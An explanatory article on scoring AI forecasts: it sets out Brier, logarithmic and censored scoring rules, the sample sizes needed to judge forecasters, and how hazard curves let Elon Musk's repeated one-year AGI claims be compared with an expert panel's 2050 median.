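# Comparing AI forecasts with different time horizons, and scoring vague predictions

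## What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is a statement about an event whose outcome nobody knows yet. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come from company leaders, surveys of researchers, groups that extend past trends, and question platforms, which are websites where people enter probabilities and get a score once the outcome is known. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date by which someone can judge it. Horizons in AI vary widely, from predictions that someone can judge within a year to predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all mental work, will arrive around 2050.

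That spread makes track records hard to compare, since short-range forecasters get results every year, while long-range forecasters may wait decades for their first. Many predictions also lack criteria for what would count as coming true. Resolving a forecast means deciding, under a stated rule, whether the event happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by staff, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main gaps.

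### The parts of a checkable forecast

Here is an invented example of a checkable forecast. "There is a 70% chance that, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, an AI-translated novel will appear on the shortlist of the Harbour Prize. A novel counts as AI-translated if its entry form names an AI program and no human translator. The prize's secretary will decide using the shortlist and the entry forms." The forecast includes an event, a deadline, a probability, and resolution criteria (the written test for whether the event happened). It also names a resolver (the person, panel or program that applies the test).

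A checkable forecast needs a specific event and a deadline. If a forecast says only that "AI has a 70% chance of making great strides in literary translation in 2027", an admirer of the technology and a sceptic can sincerely disagree about whether it came true. Without a deadline, a forecast that an AI-translated novel will be shortlisted can come true but can never fail, because such a novel could always appear on a later shortlist.

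A forecast without a probability, such as "an AI-translated novel may make the shortlist", fits either result. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old predictions by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that this problem gets worse over many forecasts. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done about as well as expected if they were 50% sure each time, but badly if they were 90% sure.

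Gaps in a forecast's criteria often go unnoticed until someone tries to judge it. Suppose the shortlist includes a novel that a program translated and an editor then reworked line by line. People who agreed on the forecast in January may find in December that they disagree about whether this novel counts, because they had different events in mind all along. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the available data are inconsistent. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers whom Open Philanthropy commissioned to grade it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which only counted people aged 15 and over.

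Writing reliable criteria for settling a forecast takes skill. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes forecasting questions, using instructions that would work equally well for people. Under these instructions, each question must define every term, including "meet" if the question is whether two presidents will meet, and give a start date as well as an end date. It must name a source that is certain to exist on the day, which rules out "according to a report by some consultancy", since the consultancy may never publish one. If a subject is too big to define, the question should ask about a part of it, such as missiles fired within 24 hours instead of "war". Even so, an expert who checked 100 of the system's questions by hand would have annulled three (withdrawn them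 without an outcome), each because the data source was unavailable. On Metaculus, a platform where people write the questions, about 8% have historically been annulled.

Many public predictions about AI fall far short of this standard. They can be vague about the probability, the outcome and the deadline, and "AI will probably match human translators within a few years" is vague about all three. "Probably" might mean 55% or 90%, so someone has to choose a number before the prediction can be scored. "Match" might mean equal marks in a blind test, or it might mean that publishers stop hiring human translators. "A few years" could be three or seven. Even two options for each term give eight readings of the sentence that are precise enough to resolve, and a forecaster can later pick the most favorable one.

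Some real forecasts are hard to check because their wording has several reasonable readings. A 1964 forecast in Open Philanthropy's collection was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a machine that does well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beats people at chess. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, because anyone can look up the figure. A vague forecast can still be graded if every reasonable reading came true or every one failed.

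### Scoring a probability

Once an event has resolved, a scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) define the two rules that matter most here in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The stated probability is p, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

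Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. A forecast of 70% on an event that happens has a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a logarithmic score of −ln 0.7 = 0.36. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.7² = 0.49 and −ln 0.3 = 1.20.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
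| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The rules differ most when a confident forecast turns out wrong. The Brier score of a single yes/no forecast can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gave 99.9% to an event that didn't happen gets a logarithmic score of 6.9, and one who gave 100% gets infinity. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.

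Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he or she believes. Plenty of sensible-looking rules fail this. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tries out a rule under which the score is simply the probability given to the actual outcome, higher being better, on the question of whether a fair die will show a six. The honest answer is 17%, and it earns 0.72 on average. A dishonest 5% earns 0.80. With the Brier score, exaggeration doesn't pay, and a line of algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes q and states p, the expected score is

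q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%. The choice between proper rules still matters. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so it is best to choose a rule before the results come in.

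A forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination to get a good average score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

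That 30% is the base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the US Weather Bureau paper behind the score, recommended it as the forecast for anyone with no skill at telling one day from another. His worked example has ten forecasts and three rainy days. The forecaster scored 0.19, where a constant 30% would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double what the formula above gives.)

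A constant forecast of this sort can serve as a baseline for measuring skill. Scores mean little without a baseline, because anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50% to coin flips, and people who forecast sport or weather may get better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters just because their subject is easier.

Bosse and colleagues generated a set of questions on events of late 2025, and about 29.2% of them resolved yes. Forecasting 29.2% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.292 × 0.708 = 0.207, and forecasting 50% every time would have given 0.25. The best AI forecaster, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. The Brier score of a whole set equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. For Gemini 3 Pro that is 0.013 − 0.085 + 0.207 = 0.135, which matches the reported score up to rounding. OpenAI's small model GPT-5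 Mini had slightly less calibration error than the full GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018) but a worse overall score (0.155 against 0.149) because its discrimination was weaker. AI agents resolved the questions with an estimated error rate of about 5%, so differences in the third decimal place mean little.

### One event is one draw

If the AI-translated novel makes the shortlist, that result is little help in judging whether 70% was a good forecast. A probability describes a distribution of possible outcomes, and we observe only one draw from it.

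If a rival said 60% and the true chance was 70%, the formula above gives the first forecaster an expected Brier score of 0.21 and the rival 0.22. On any single question, chance affects the scores far more than this 0.01 gap. In the three cases out of ten where the novel misses the shortlist, the rival scores 0.36 against the first forecaster's 0.49 and looks like the better judge.

It takes a surprising number of questions to get past this. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, has a formula meant for factories that count defective products, and it works equally well for forecasts. Say a forecaster gives 60% to each of N independent questions, when events of this kind really happen 70% of the time. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if 60% is right (a two-sided test, which puts 1.96 into the formula), and it should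 catch the error 80% of the time if the true rate is 70% (80% power, which puts in 0.842). Then

N ≥ [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]²

N ≥ [(0.960 + 0.386) / 0.1]² ≈ 181

If the rates are swapped, so the forecaster says 70% and the truth is 60%, it takes about 172 questions to tell them apart, so 180 is a reasonable round figure in both cases. With 20 questions, the two rates predict 14 and 12 successes, and chance alone typically moves the count by about two. A person who makes ten checkable predictions about AI a year would need 18 years to reach 180.

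Comparing two forecasters directly is no easier. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Bosse (2023) used simulations to compare a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, with others whose probabilities contained random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test found the difference statistically significant less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

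Those questions were also independent, but questions about AI often aren't. One strong new model can cause a dozen of them to resolve "yes" in the same week. Because these answers share a cause, they provide much less information than a dozen independent ones.

### Three statements about one curve

Forecasts phrased as "within 12 months", "by 2050" and "median date 2040" all give points on the same curve, F(t), the cumulative probability that the event has happened by date t. For a forecast made on 1 January 2027, "5% within 12 months" puts the curve at 5% at the end of 2027, and "70% by 2050" puts it at 70% at the end of 2050. "Median date 2040" means the curve crosses 50% in 2040. It does not single out 2040 as the year of the event, because the forecaster sees an even chance that the event comes later or never.

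The probability that an event happens by a given date can stay flat as the date moves later, but it can't fall, so it is inconsistent to give an event a 10% chance within 12 months and an 8% chance by 2050. If the event may never happen, the probability levels off below 100%.

The curve's shape between points depends on the hazard, the rate at which the event happens per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is a constant h per year, then F(t) = 1 − e^(−ht), with t in years from the forecast. A median at the end of 2040 is 14 years away, so h = ln 2 / 14, or about 0.05 a year. That gives a probability of 4.8% for the first 12 months and 70% by the end of 2050. But a forecaster may well think the hazard grows as the technology improves. If it starts at zero and rises in proportion to the time elapsed, the same median gives quite different probabilities for earlier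 and later dates.

| Hazard | Within 12 months | By end of 2040 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.8% | 50% | 70% |
| Rising in proportion to time | 0.4% | 50% | 87% |

Two people can share a median date of 2040 for an event and still differ by a factor of nearly 14 on the probability that it happens in the coming year. Comparing a median date with a one-year forecast therefore requires knowing more of the forecaster's probability distribution than the median.

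If a forecaster gives a probability that the event will happen by each date, the whole curve can be scored. The continuous ranked probability score, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, is the Brier score for the yes/no question "Will it happen by date x?", added up over every possible x. If the event happens in 2035, the question resolves no for the end of 2030 and yes for the end of 2040, and the probability at each date is scored against the answer. All these answers follow from one date, so they count as a single observation. Until the event happens, only the part of the curve up to the present can be scored.

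## One-year claims against a date of 2050

Elon Musk has said several times that AI will overtake people within a year or two. In April 2024 he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). In June 2026, according to NDTV, he thought AI "unequivocally smarter than humans in every way" was probably no more than a year or two away. On 31 August 2026 he posted that by the end of 2027 AI would have superhuman ability at "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)". Raj, in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (2026), traces the post to an exchange about AI agents that break into computer systems.

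The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

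Musk's forecast of 2027 and the experts' forecast of 2050 differ in almost every part that a scorer needs, so they don't amount to a single disagreement over the date.

| | Musk, 31 August 2026 | Expert panel, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI can do anything digital at a superhuman level | More than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | Before 2100, with a median of 2050 |
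| Probability | None stated ("will") | 80% for the event, 50% for the median date |
| Condition | None | The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Resolver | None | The panelists |

### Different events, probabilities and conditions

The panel's question defines AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, with human performance in 2025 as the yardstick. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. (A footnote in the institute's post has a different wording, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

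Either event could happen without the other. A system that beats everyone at every digital task but costs fifty times as much as a human worker would make Musk's claim true but fail the panel's cost test. A cheap system that beats 90% of professionals but loses to the best ones could pass the panel's tests, and Musk's claim would still be false. The panel's event also requires a majority of panelists to agree that AGI exists, which might take a while.

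Musk rarely gives a probability. Sherwood News lists one exception, from October 2025, when he gave his company's Grok 5 model a 10% chance of becoming the first AGI. That estimate covers only one model, so readers can infer little from it about how sure he was that some company would build AGI. For his other claims, a scorer has to assign a probability to "probably" or "will".

The condition on the panel's dates is easy to overlook. The median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives

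0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050

The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The panel's curve therefore crosses 50% between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between those two points puts the crossing at about 2057. These figures are rough because the 80% and the dates are separate medians, so their product may not match any one panelist's forecast.

### Turning 2050 into a one-year probability

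Suppose Musk and the panel did mean the same event. To compare their forecasts, we need the panel's probability for the next year or so, which the AGI question did not cover. We can try to estimate it from the 40% by 2050, counting 24 years from 2026.

With a constant hazard,

h = −ln(1 − 0.40) / 24 = 0.0213 a year

F(1) = 1 − e^(−0.0213) = 2.1%

Over the 16 months from Musk's August post to his deadline, the same hazard gives 2.8%.

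If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to time, the exponent grows with the square of the time elapsed, so the first year gets 1/24² of the total:

F(1) = 1 − e^(−0.511/576) = 0.09%

Both curves pass through 40% in 2050, but their probabilities for the first 12 months differ by a factor of about 24. The panel's other dates help somewhat in choosing between them.

| | First 12 months | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Before 2100 |
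|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, including the chance of no AGI | not given | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Constant hazard | 2.1% | 24% | 40% | 56% | 79% |
| Rising hazard | 0.09% | 14% | 40% | 74% | 99% |

The constant hazard fits the panel's dates fairly well, and the rising one is far too high by the end of the century, but this doesn't settle the probability for the first year. A cumulative probability can't fall, so the 20% by 2039 only limits the figure for the first 12 months to between 0% and 20%. Panelists could agree on 2039, 2050 and 2065 and still disagree about that figure. Those who think AGI needs at least five more years of research would put it near 0%, while any who think current methods will either work very soon or not for a long time would put it much higher.

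A forecast that runs for decades therefore doesn't determine the probability for any single year. The best way to compare the panel with Musk is to ask the panelists for a probability by the end of 2027. Without that, 2.1% is a reasonable illustration, and the rest of the arithmetic here uses it.

### What a year without the event proves

Suppose that 12 months pass and the event doesn't happen. One forecaster had given it 2.1% and a bold rival had given it 90%. The likelihood ratio measures how far the result favors one of them. It is the probability that the first forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the rival gave to it:

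(1 − 0.021) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.979 / 0.10 ≈ 9.8

The quiet year favors the first forecast over the second by about 10 to 1. Someone who started with even odds between the two should now put about 91% on the first.

Suppose the rival had said 10%. The ratio is 0.979 / 0.90 = 1.09, and someone who started at even odds should move only to 52%. Yet a 10% chance of AGI every year is a very different view from the panel's, because it implies a better than even chance within seven years.

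Further quiet years add evidence slowly. If both forecasters keep the same hazard, the ratios multiply from year to year, because each year's probability already assumes that the event hasn't happened yet. A yearly probability of 10% corresponds to a hazard of 0.105, so the number of years needed to reach 10 to 1 is

ln 10 / (0.105 − 0.021) ≈ 27

By then it would be 2053, which is past the panel's median date.

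A failed one-year claim also counts against Musk by about 10 to 1 if his "probably" means 90%, but by only 2.2 to 1 if it means 55%. A year without the predicted event barely helps us choose between the two curves in the table above, since both make the event unlikely in that year, at 2.1% and 0.09%.

If the event happens within the year, the evidence is much stronger. It favors the 90% forecast over the 2.1% forecast by 43 to 1, and the 10% forecast over the 2.1% forecast by nearly 5 to 1. It would take more than 18 earlier years without the event to cancel out that last ratio. So a cautious forecaster's long record of being right about AGI can lose most of its value as soon as AGI arrives.

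### Why raw Brier scores mislead

A cautious forecaster's record also looks better than it is when people compare average Brier scores across different questions. A forecaster who correctly states a probability p should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p).

| True probability | Expected Brier score of a calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

The gap between 0.02 and 0.25 comes entirely from the choice of questions, and it can appear even within one person's record. A forecaster who follows the constant-hazard curve expects a score of 0.02 on "AGI within 12 months" and 0.24 on "AGI by 2050", although both answers express the same belief.

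One way to correct for this is a skill score, which compares the forecaster with a baseline on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of 100 events and two of them happen. The average score is 0.02. The baseline of always forecasting the 2% base rate gets the same score, so the forecaster's skill is zero. Another forecaster scores 0.15 on questions where half of the events happen. The baseline scores 0.25 there, so this forecaster has a skill of 0.4, despite a raw score more than seven times as high.

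AGI has no base rate in the ordinary sense, because it has never arrived. The practical baseline is another forecast of the same event over the same period. Someone who gives AGI a 0% chance of arriving each year gets a perfect Brier score of 0 every year until it arrives, but that is only slightly better than the 0.0004 someone gets for saying 2%.

### Scoring a forecast before the event happens

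The panel's forecast covers most of a century, and waiting until AGI arrives to score it would be a waste. Until then the date of AGI is right-censored, which means scorers know only that it is later than today. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) set out how to score such forecasts. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where the problem comes up with floods. A seven-day forecast may give the time when a river will pass a certain height, but in most cases the river doesn't reach that height within the seven days.

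Their method picks a cut-off time τ and scores only the part of the curve before it. Let t be the time when the event happens, F(s) the forecast probability that it happens by time s, and f the slope of F. The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

twCRPS = ∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

The term 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The only change from the ordinary CRPS is that the sum over dates stops at the cut-off. The threshold-weighted logarithmic score is

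twLogS = −ln f(t) if the event happens before τ

twLogS = −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it does not

Here is what the two scores give after one year without the event, with time in years and a constant hazard for each forecaster.

| Forecast for the first 12 months | twCRPS | twLogS |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.00015 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 2.30 |

The logarithmic scores in the first and last rows differ by 2.28, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 9.8. Logarithmic scores therefore give the same information as the likelihood ratio, and scorers can add them up over the years.

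Both scores are proper for the part of the curve before the cut-off, but several simpler methods are not. The most natural one is to wait a while and then score only the events that have happened. Taggart and colleagues show what goes wrong in a simulation of 10,000 products that break down after six months on average. Each product's lifetime is the sum of three random parts, and the forecasters know different amounts about them:

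- Hannah knows two of the three parts and forecasts correctly from them.
- Penny knows the same two parts but predicts breakdowns too early.
- Omar also knows the same two parts but predicts breakdowns too late.
- Muli knows only one part and forecasts correctly from it.

Hannah should win, since nobody knows more than she does and she makes no mistakes.

| Mean score (lower is better) | CRPS, only products that broke within 4 months | twCRPS, all products, cut-off 6 months | twCRPS, all products, cut-off 12 months |
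|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Penny | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Omar | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |
| Muli | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |

After four months, about 21% of the products have broken. Penny comes first if we score only those, because they favor a forecaster who always predicts early breakdowns. The same would happen if someone in 2030 graded only the AI predictions whose events had happened by then. People who expect everything soon would look best because their misses would not be counted.

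A second method scores the whole curve if the event has happened and only the part before the cut-off if it hasn't. Penny also beats Hannah under this rule, in a test with a two-month cut-off. The threshold-weighted scores avoid this problem by cutting every curve at the same point, whether or not the event has happened.

Even a proper score can rank imperfect forecasters differently at different cut-offs. Omar beats Muli at six months but loses to him at 12 months. Omar's extra knowledge helps him most with early breakdowns, but his habit of predicting late dates hurts his score more as time goes on, and Muli overtakes him at around six and a half to seven months. Under the logarithmic score, Omar is ahead at both cut-offs. A ranking of AGI forecasters in 2030 could likewise reverse by 2050 without any error in the scoring. Scorers should therefore choose the scoring rule and cut-off in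 advance and state both with the result.

Many forecasters give a single date and no curve. If the date is a median, it can still be scored. The scorer replaces any date after the cut-off with the cut-off itself, then measures the gap between the forecast and actual dates. For example, the panel's overall median is about 2057. With a cut-off of 2040, the panel's error is zero if AGI hasn't arrived by then. If AGI arrives in 2035, the error is five years, although the full gap is 22. With this cut-off, medians of 2057 and 2500 get the same score.

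Means don't work this way. Suppose the cut-off is ten years, and two forecasters both put 90% on an event happening after exactly one year. One puts the other 10% on year 11, and the second puts it on year 50. Their medians are both one year, but their means are 2.0 and 5.9 years. Both forecasts give the same probabilities for the first ten years, so no score based on those years can reward each forecaster for stating the right mean. A mean date for AGI is also infinite if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. The threshold-weighted scores can handle that chance because they only use the curve up to the cut-off.

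These methods remove a bias, but they don't add data. The Bureau of Meteorology compared two flood systems on 665 occasions and found a statistically significant difference, even though the river stayed below the minor flood level for the whole seven days on more than 81% of them. AGI is a single event, and scoring forecasts of it every year doesn't create a comparable number of separate cases.

### A deadline that moves every year

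Musk's deadline has moved almost as fast as the calendar. Between April 2024 and August 2026, a period of nearly 29 months, it went from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. He made several other claims along the way:

- In the April 2024 interview he also said that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years", as Tangermann reported in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter*.
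- In May 2024, when someone asked how long it would be until AGI, he replied "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).
- In October 2024 he expected AI to do anything a human can do within a year or two, according to Fortune (2024).
- In January 2026 he said that AI smarter than any human might come by the end of that year and "No later than next year", according to ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026*.
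- In September 2026 he gave the end of 2027 or 2028 for AI that outperforms people in all fields, as Mehta (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of such claims, quotes the April 2024 and August 2026 versions and argues that Musk just pushed the date back. This describes the pattern fairly, but the predicted event changed too. The 2024 version was about being smarter than any one person, while the 2026 version covers every digital task and leaves out physical ones. A scorer should therefore judge each claim by its own wording and deadline, and a new claim shouldn't cancel an old one. The two claims from April and May 2024 that pointed to 2025 are so similar that they should count as one observation.

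If a forecaster repeats the same claim every year, the yearly logarithmic scores can be added. Three failed claims at 90% give a total penalty of 3 × 2.30 = 6.9, the same as one failed claim at 99.9%. The next table shows the totals for three forecasters who repeat the same one-year probability until the event happens.

| Event happens in | 90% every year | 10% every year | 2.1% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
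| Year 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Year 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Year 3 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Year 10 | 20.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Year 25 | 55.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

A forecaster who says 90% every year will eventually be right if the event happens, but being right once doesn't make up for many failures. This forecaster scores better than one who says 10% every year only if the event comes in the first year, and they tie if it comes in the second. A forecaster who says 2.1% every year scores better than the 10% forecaster only if the event hasn't happened before year 20.

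A bet can supply some of what these claims lack, because both sides have to agree on a test, a deadline and a judge. It also gives a rough probability, since an even-money bet is only attractive to someone who thinks they have more than a 50% chance of winning. After Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus offered him a wager in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022). Marcus offered $1 million against the April 2024 claim, and his *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* records an investor's offer to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus offered another $1 million against the August 2026 claim, and says that Musk answered neither of his $1 million offers. We can't infer from this what probability Musk had in mind, since people turn down bets for many reasons.

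Without an agreed judge, the forecaster may end up deciding whether the claim came true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified. Two days after the announcement, Musk wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint reported in *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post.

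Others saw the same news differently. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). VentureBeat noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, and that robots can't match an eight-year-old child.

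LeCun's objection counts against the June 2026 claim, which was about AI smarter than people "in every way". It has little bearing on the August claim, which left out physical tasks, or on the panel's definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical work. The proof is strong evidence of ability in mathematics, but it doesn't settle either of those two, because the August claim covers everything digital, and the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and includes a limit on cost.

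The April 2024 claim is easier to judge, because Musk's later statements count against it. In January 2026, after its deadline had passed, he was still saying that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of the year. His later claims are harder to judge. On 30 November 2026, AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* quoted a post in which he wrote that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields of human activity", which makes the broadest version of the claim a prediction about the future again.

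## What resolved forecasts show about accuracy at longer range

No AGI forecast has been confirmed by the arrival of AGI, so most of the evidence on how accuracy changes with horizon comes from forecasts on other subjects. Two hobbyist platforms have tens of thousands of resolved forecasts, most made less than a year ahead. A few studies cover horizons of 20 years or more, but with far fewer forecasts.

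### A puzzle in the platform data

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, tests whether forecasts get worse as the horizon grows. It uses about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older and less formal site where anyone can judge whether a prediction came true. All the questions had yes/no answers, and each forecast got a Brier score. Horizons, measured from the forecast to the date the question resolved, ranged from a day to ten years.

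The 48,000 Metaculus entries are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 557 questions and neighboring entries on a question are often nearly identical. The site published only the community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, at up to 101 points in each question's life.

How accuracy changes with horizon depends on which forecasts we compare. The correlations below are between horizon and Brier score, so a positive number means that accuracy is worse at longer horizons.

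| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts, whatever the question | Slightly worse at longer horizons (0.02) | Slightly better (−0.02) |
| Whole questions against each other | No clear difference (−0.01) | Slightly better for longer questions (−0.05) |
| Forecasts on the same question | Earlier forecasts worse | Earlier forecasts worse |

All four correlations are close to zero. A 2021 follow-up that niplav cites shows the pattern more clearly, using 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook.

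| Horizon | Forecasts | Mean Brier score | Score expected with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

These people scored better on events more than five years away than on events in the coming year, but nearly all of the improvement seems to come from questions on which they felt able to give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. The last column gives the average of p(1 − p), the expected score of a calibrated forecaster. It falls by 0.020 between the first row and the last, and the actual score falls by 0.022.

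We can't determine from the same data how far ahead people can forecast. When niplav estimated the horizon at which the pooled Metaculus forecasts become no better than guessing, fitting one type of curve gave 3.6 years and fitting another gave one day.

### How the mix of questions reverses the result

Distant forecasts can look better just because people ask different kinds of questions about the near and far future. In this invented example, a group forecasts close elections and whether old institutions, such as a 300-year-old university, will still exist. The cells show mean Brier scores, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

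| | Under a year ahead | Over a year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Close elections | 0.20 (80) | 0.24 (20) |
| Survival of old institutions | 0.05 (20) | 0.08 (80) |
| All forecasts | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The group does worse at longer range on both kinds of question. Yet its overall score improves from 0.17 at short range to 0.11 at long range, because most of its short-range forecasts are about elections and most of its long-range ones are about universities, where it scores better. With equal numbers of each kind, the scores would be 0.125 at short range and 0.16 at long range. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

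One way to remove the effect is to subtract each question's average Brier score from the score of every forecast on it. This leaves only the difference between early and late forecasts on the same question. A reanalysis of niplav's data did this and found that accuracy gets very slightly worse at longer range on both platforms.

Base rates also differ. Metaculus questions that stay open longer resolve yes somewhat less often, which makes good Brier scores easier to get.

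### Questions that end early

A second problem is that the long-range questions that have resolved so far are disproportionately the ones whose events came early. A question like "Will this happen by the end of 2035?" can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but it can't resolve no until the end of 2035. Metaculus opened in 2015, so any of its 25-year questions that have already resolved did so early.

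Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 20% chance of happening within ten years. Twenty of them happen, ten in the first five years and ten in the next five.

| Questions scored | Number | Events that happened | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that have resolved after five years | 10 | 10 | 0.64 |
| All 100, after ten years | 100 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Only those that stayed open more than five years | 90 | 10 | 0.11 |

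After five years, this perfectly calibrated forecaster appears very inaccurate. Someone who gave 90% to every event would score 0.01 after five years but 0.65 after ten. The same bias put Penny first when Taggart and colleagues scored only the products that had already broken.

Waiting until every deadline has passed solves that problem, but another remains if we sort the questions by how long they stayed open. The forecaster then scores 0.64 on questions that closed within five years and 0.11 on the rest, and so seems more accurate at longer range, even though all 100 forecasts have the same date and the same deadline. Both PredictionBook analyses measured horizons to the date each question actually resolved, so this effect may explain part of their result. A fairer analysis would sort forecasts by the deadline in the question and include only those whose deadline has passed.

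The same sorting may also affect another finding from the follow-up. On both platforms, events happened less often than people forecast, and the gap was larger at longer horizons. The follow-up's correction for PredictionBook lowers a 50% forecast to about 45% at horizons under a year and to about 32% at horizons over five years. At the longer horizons, the correction didn't work very well on the half of the data not used to fit it, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

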